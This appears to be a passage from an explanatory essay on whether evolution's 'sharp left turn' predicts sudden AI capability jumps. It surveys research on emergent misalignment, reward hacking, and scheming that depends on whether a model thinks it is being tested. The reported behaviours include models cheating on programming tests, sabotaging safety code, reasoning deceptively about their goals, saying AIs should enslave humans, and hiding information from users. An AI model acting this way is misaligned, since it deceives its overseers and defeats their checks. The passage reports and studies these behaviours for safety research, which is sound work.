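Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, recovering the computation used for all earlier models would add only about 11% to what the newest uses (a tenth, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth and so on). Pope thinks a jump like the human one would require developers to make an obvious mistake: giving billions of times more resources to learning inside a system than to the process that shapes it, and then throwing away the results.

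Pope's explanation of the human jump leaves open why, if keeping knowledge was so valuable, only one lineage learned to build on it without limit. Animals had ways of passing on learning long before humans did. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and beavers inherit dams. Perhaps culture could not accumulate until brains had become good enough at copying and improving ideas. In that case, a modest improvement in individual brains set off a huge change in what humans could do together, which would bring Pope's explanation closer to Soares's picture.

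### How much the human jump tells us about AI

Mowshowitz objects to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes, a sharp left turn in AI would have seemed less likely. Because that outcome would have lowered our estimate, what actually happened has to raise it at least a little.

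We can put numbers on the disagreement. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that intelligent systems in general tend to jump suddenly in ability, and that a human jump had a 90% chance of happening if so. How far the human case should raise the 10% depends on how likely the jump was without any such tendency:

| Chance of a human jump without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the jump |
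|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |

Pope thinks culture would have made the jump nearly certain anyway, so his view belongs in the top row. Mowshowitz's rule still holds there, but we would also have learned nothing from a gradual history. The middle row seems more reasonable, because nobody knows exactly why human culture took off when it did. If that row is right, the human case is weak evidence for a general tendency, and detailed knowledge of how AI systems learn could easily outweigh it.

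Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast by other means, such as doing AI research or gathering new data for its own training. Mowshowitz thinks these closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, which is how Pope explains the jump in human abilities. Mowshowitz would expect progress to become faster by orders of magnitude if AI systems could do the work of human researchers, with many copies running at high speed.

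The size of the effect depends on what the AI systems can't yet do. If they did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at the usual speed, research would be ten times as fast. For it to be a thousand times as fast, the work left to people could take no more than 0.1% of the original time. Experiments that need months of computing would also slow research. Mowshowitz allows for a period of partial automation and still expects the whole change to take a few years at most, which he considers sharp enough.

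Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether safety techniques would keep up with improvements in ability. Pope lists eight methods for making models behave well and eleven recent improvements in ability, and expects no serious conflict between any of the 88 pairs. Anyone can test this prediction by trying a pair together. But the improvements on his list are fairly small, and tests on current systems can't rule out Mowshowitz's fear that methods that work at today's level of ability will fail at a much higher one.

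### Learning that keeps going

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones are good and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics than anyone taught them. This kind of progress requires new ideas, a way to choose among them, and a way to keep the best ones to build on. Evolution has equivalents of all three for genes, but it can select a variant only after the variant has been tried out.

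An AI that had all three in every subject could move far beyond what people know, which Byrnes calls a sharp left turn. In January 2025 he thought that no publicly available model had them to any significant degree. That is now less clear, because the search method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues combines all three, though only for problems that a computer can score. Byrnes is more interested in subjects such as philosophy and running a business, where a computer cannot score the answers.

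One of Byrnes's readers expected progress to be gradual, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed to train a model grows with the twentieth power of its accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would then take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Byrnes replied that humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, yet went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by continuing to learn. An AI that could keep learning this way would not need a larger training run to become more capable.

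This is a serious objection to forecasts that look only at computing power. It doesn't imply that the change would be sudden, and Byrnes himself would bet on a change more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. Humans took tens of thousands of years, so their example can't show whether an AI would need an afternoon or a decade.

### What researchers have found in trained models

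Hubinger and colleagues had few examples from neural networks when they wrote about inner misalignment in 2019, but researchers have since produced many. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model a chosen set of questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, and some said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

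The team also ran a version in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed, but this model did not become hostile. The first model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly supply bad code, and to have applied it elsewhere. The researchers picked the questions behind the 20% figure, so it is not a typical rate, and the model answered most of those questions normally.

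Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used conditions closer to those in which companies train models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they started with a model that had been given text about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that every test appeared to pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time.

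After further training on ordinary conversations, this model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working on tasks by itself. A much simpler and more effective remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers had made it easy for the model to discover how to cheat, so these figures don't measure how often released models cheat or misbehave in other ways.

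Developers can also train models to misbehave less. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two of OpenAI's models to consult rules against deception before acting. They report that o3's rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, fell from 13% to 0.4% over a wide range of tests. But the trained models also noticed more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that noticing this made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models think they aren't being tested.

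Outside planned experiments, the Hugging Face agents tried to trick their scoring program. This looks like the taste for sucralose, because they pursued a sign of success instead of success itself. But many of them had impossible tasks, so their behaviour may reflect how they act under pressure more than a lasting goal.

### Whether the comparison is still needed

The comparison with evolution is no longer needed to support the weak claim, because there is now evidence from trained models. The CoinRun agent and the cheating model both behaved in ways their developers did not want, and both came from the kind of training the claim is about. We can accept this evidence without deciding whether a genome is more like a program or a set of values.

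The same research gives the strong claim less support. The outcome changed greatly when researchers moved a few coins, altered the reason for a request or added a line to the instructions. Whether a trained model picks up bad goals therefore seems to depend on details that developers can control, if they know which ones matter. Neither a general rule that training usually fails nor one that it usually works would have predicted this. Researchers can directly measure how often current models misbehave, so they don't need to infer it from evolution.

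They can't yet run such a count on a system far more capable than any person. Human history is our only example of minds gaining that much power over their surroundings, and our behaviour changed in ways that would have been hard to predict from our ancestors' lives. We can't use this example to calculate how likely a disaster is, but it is a good reason to test how models behave when they gain new options, and to be wary of good results from tests in which they had few.
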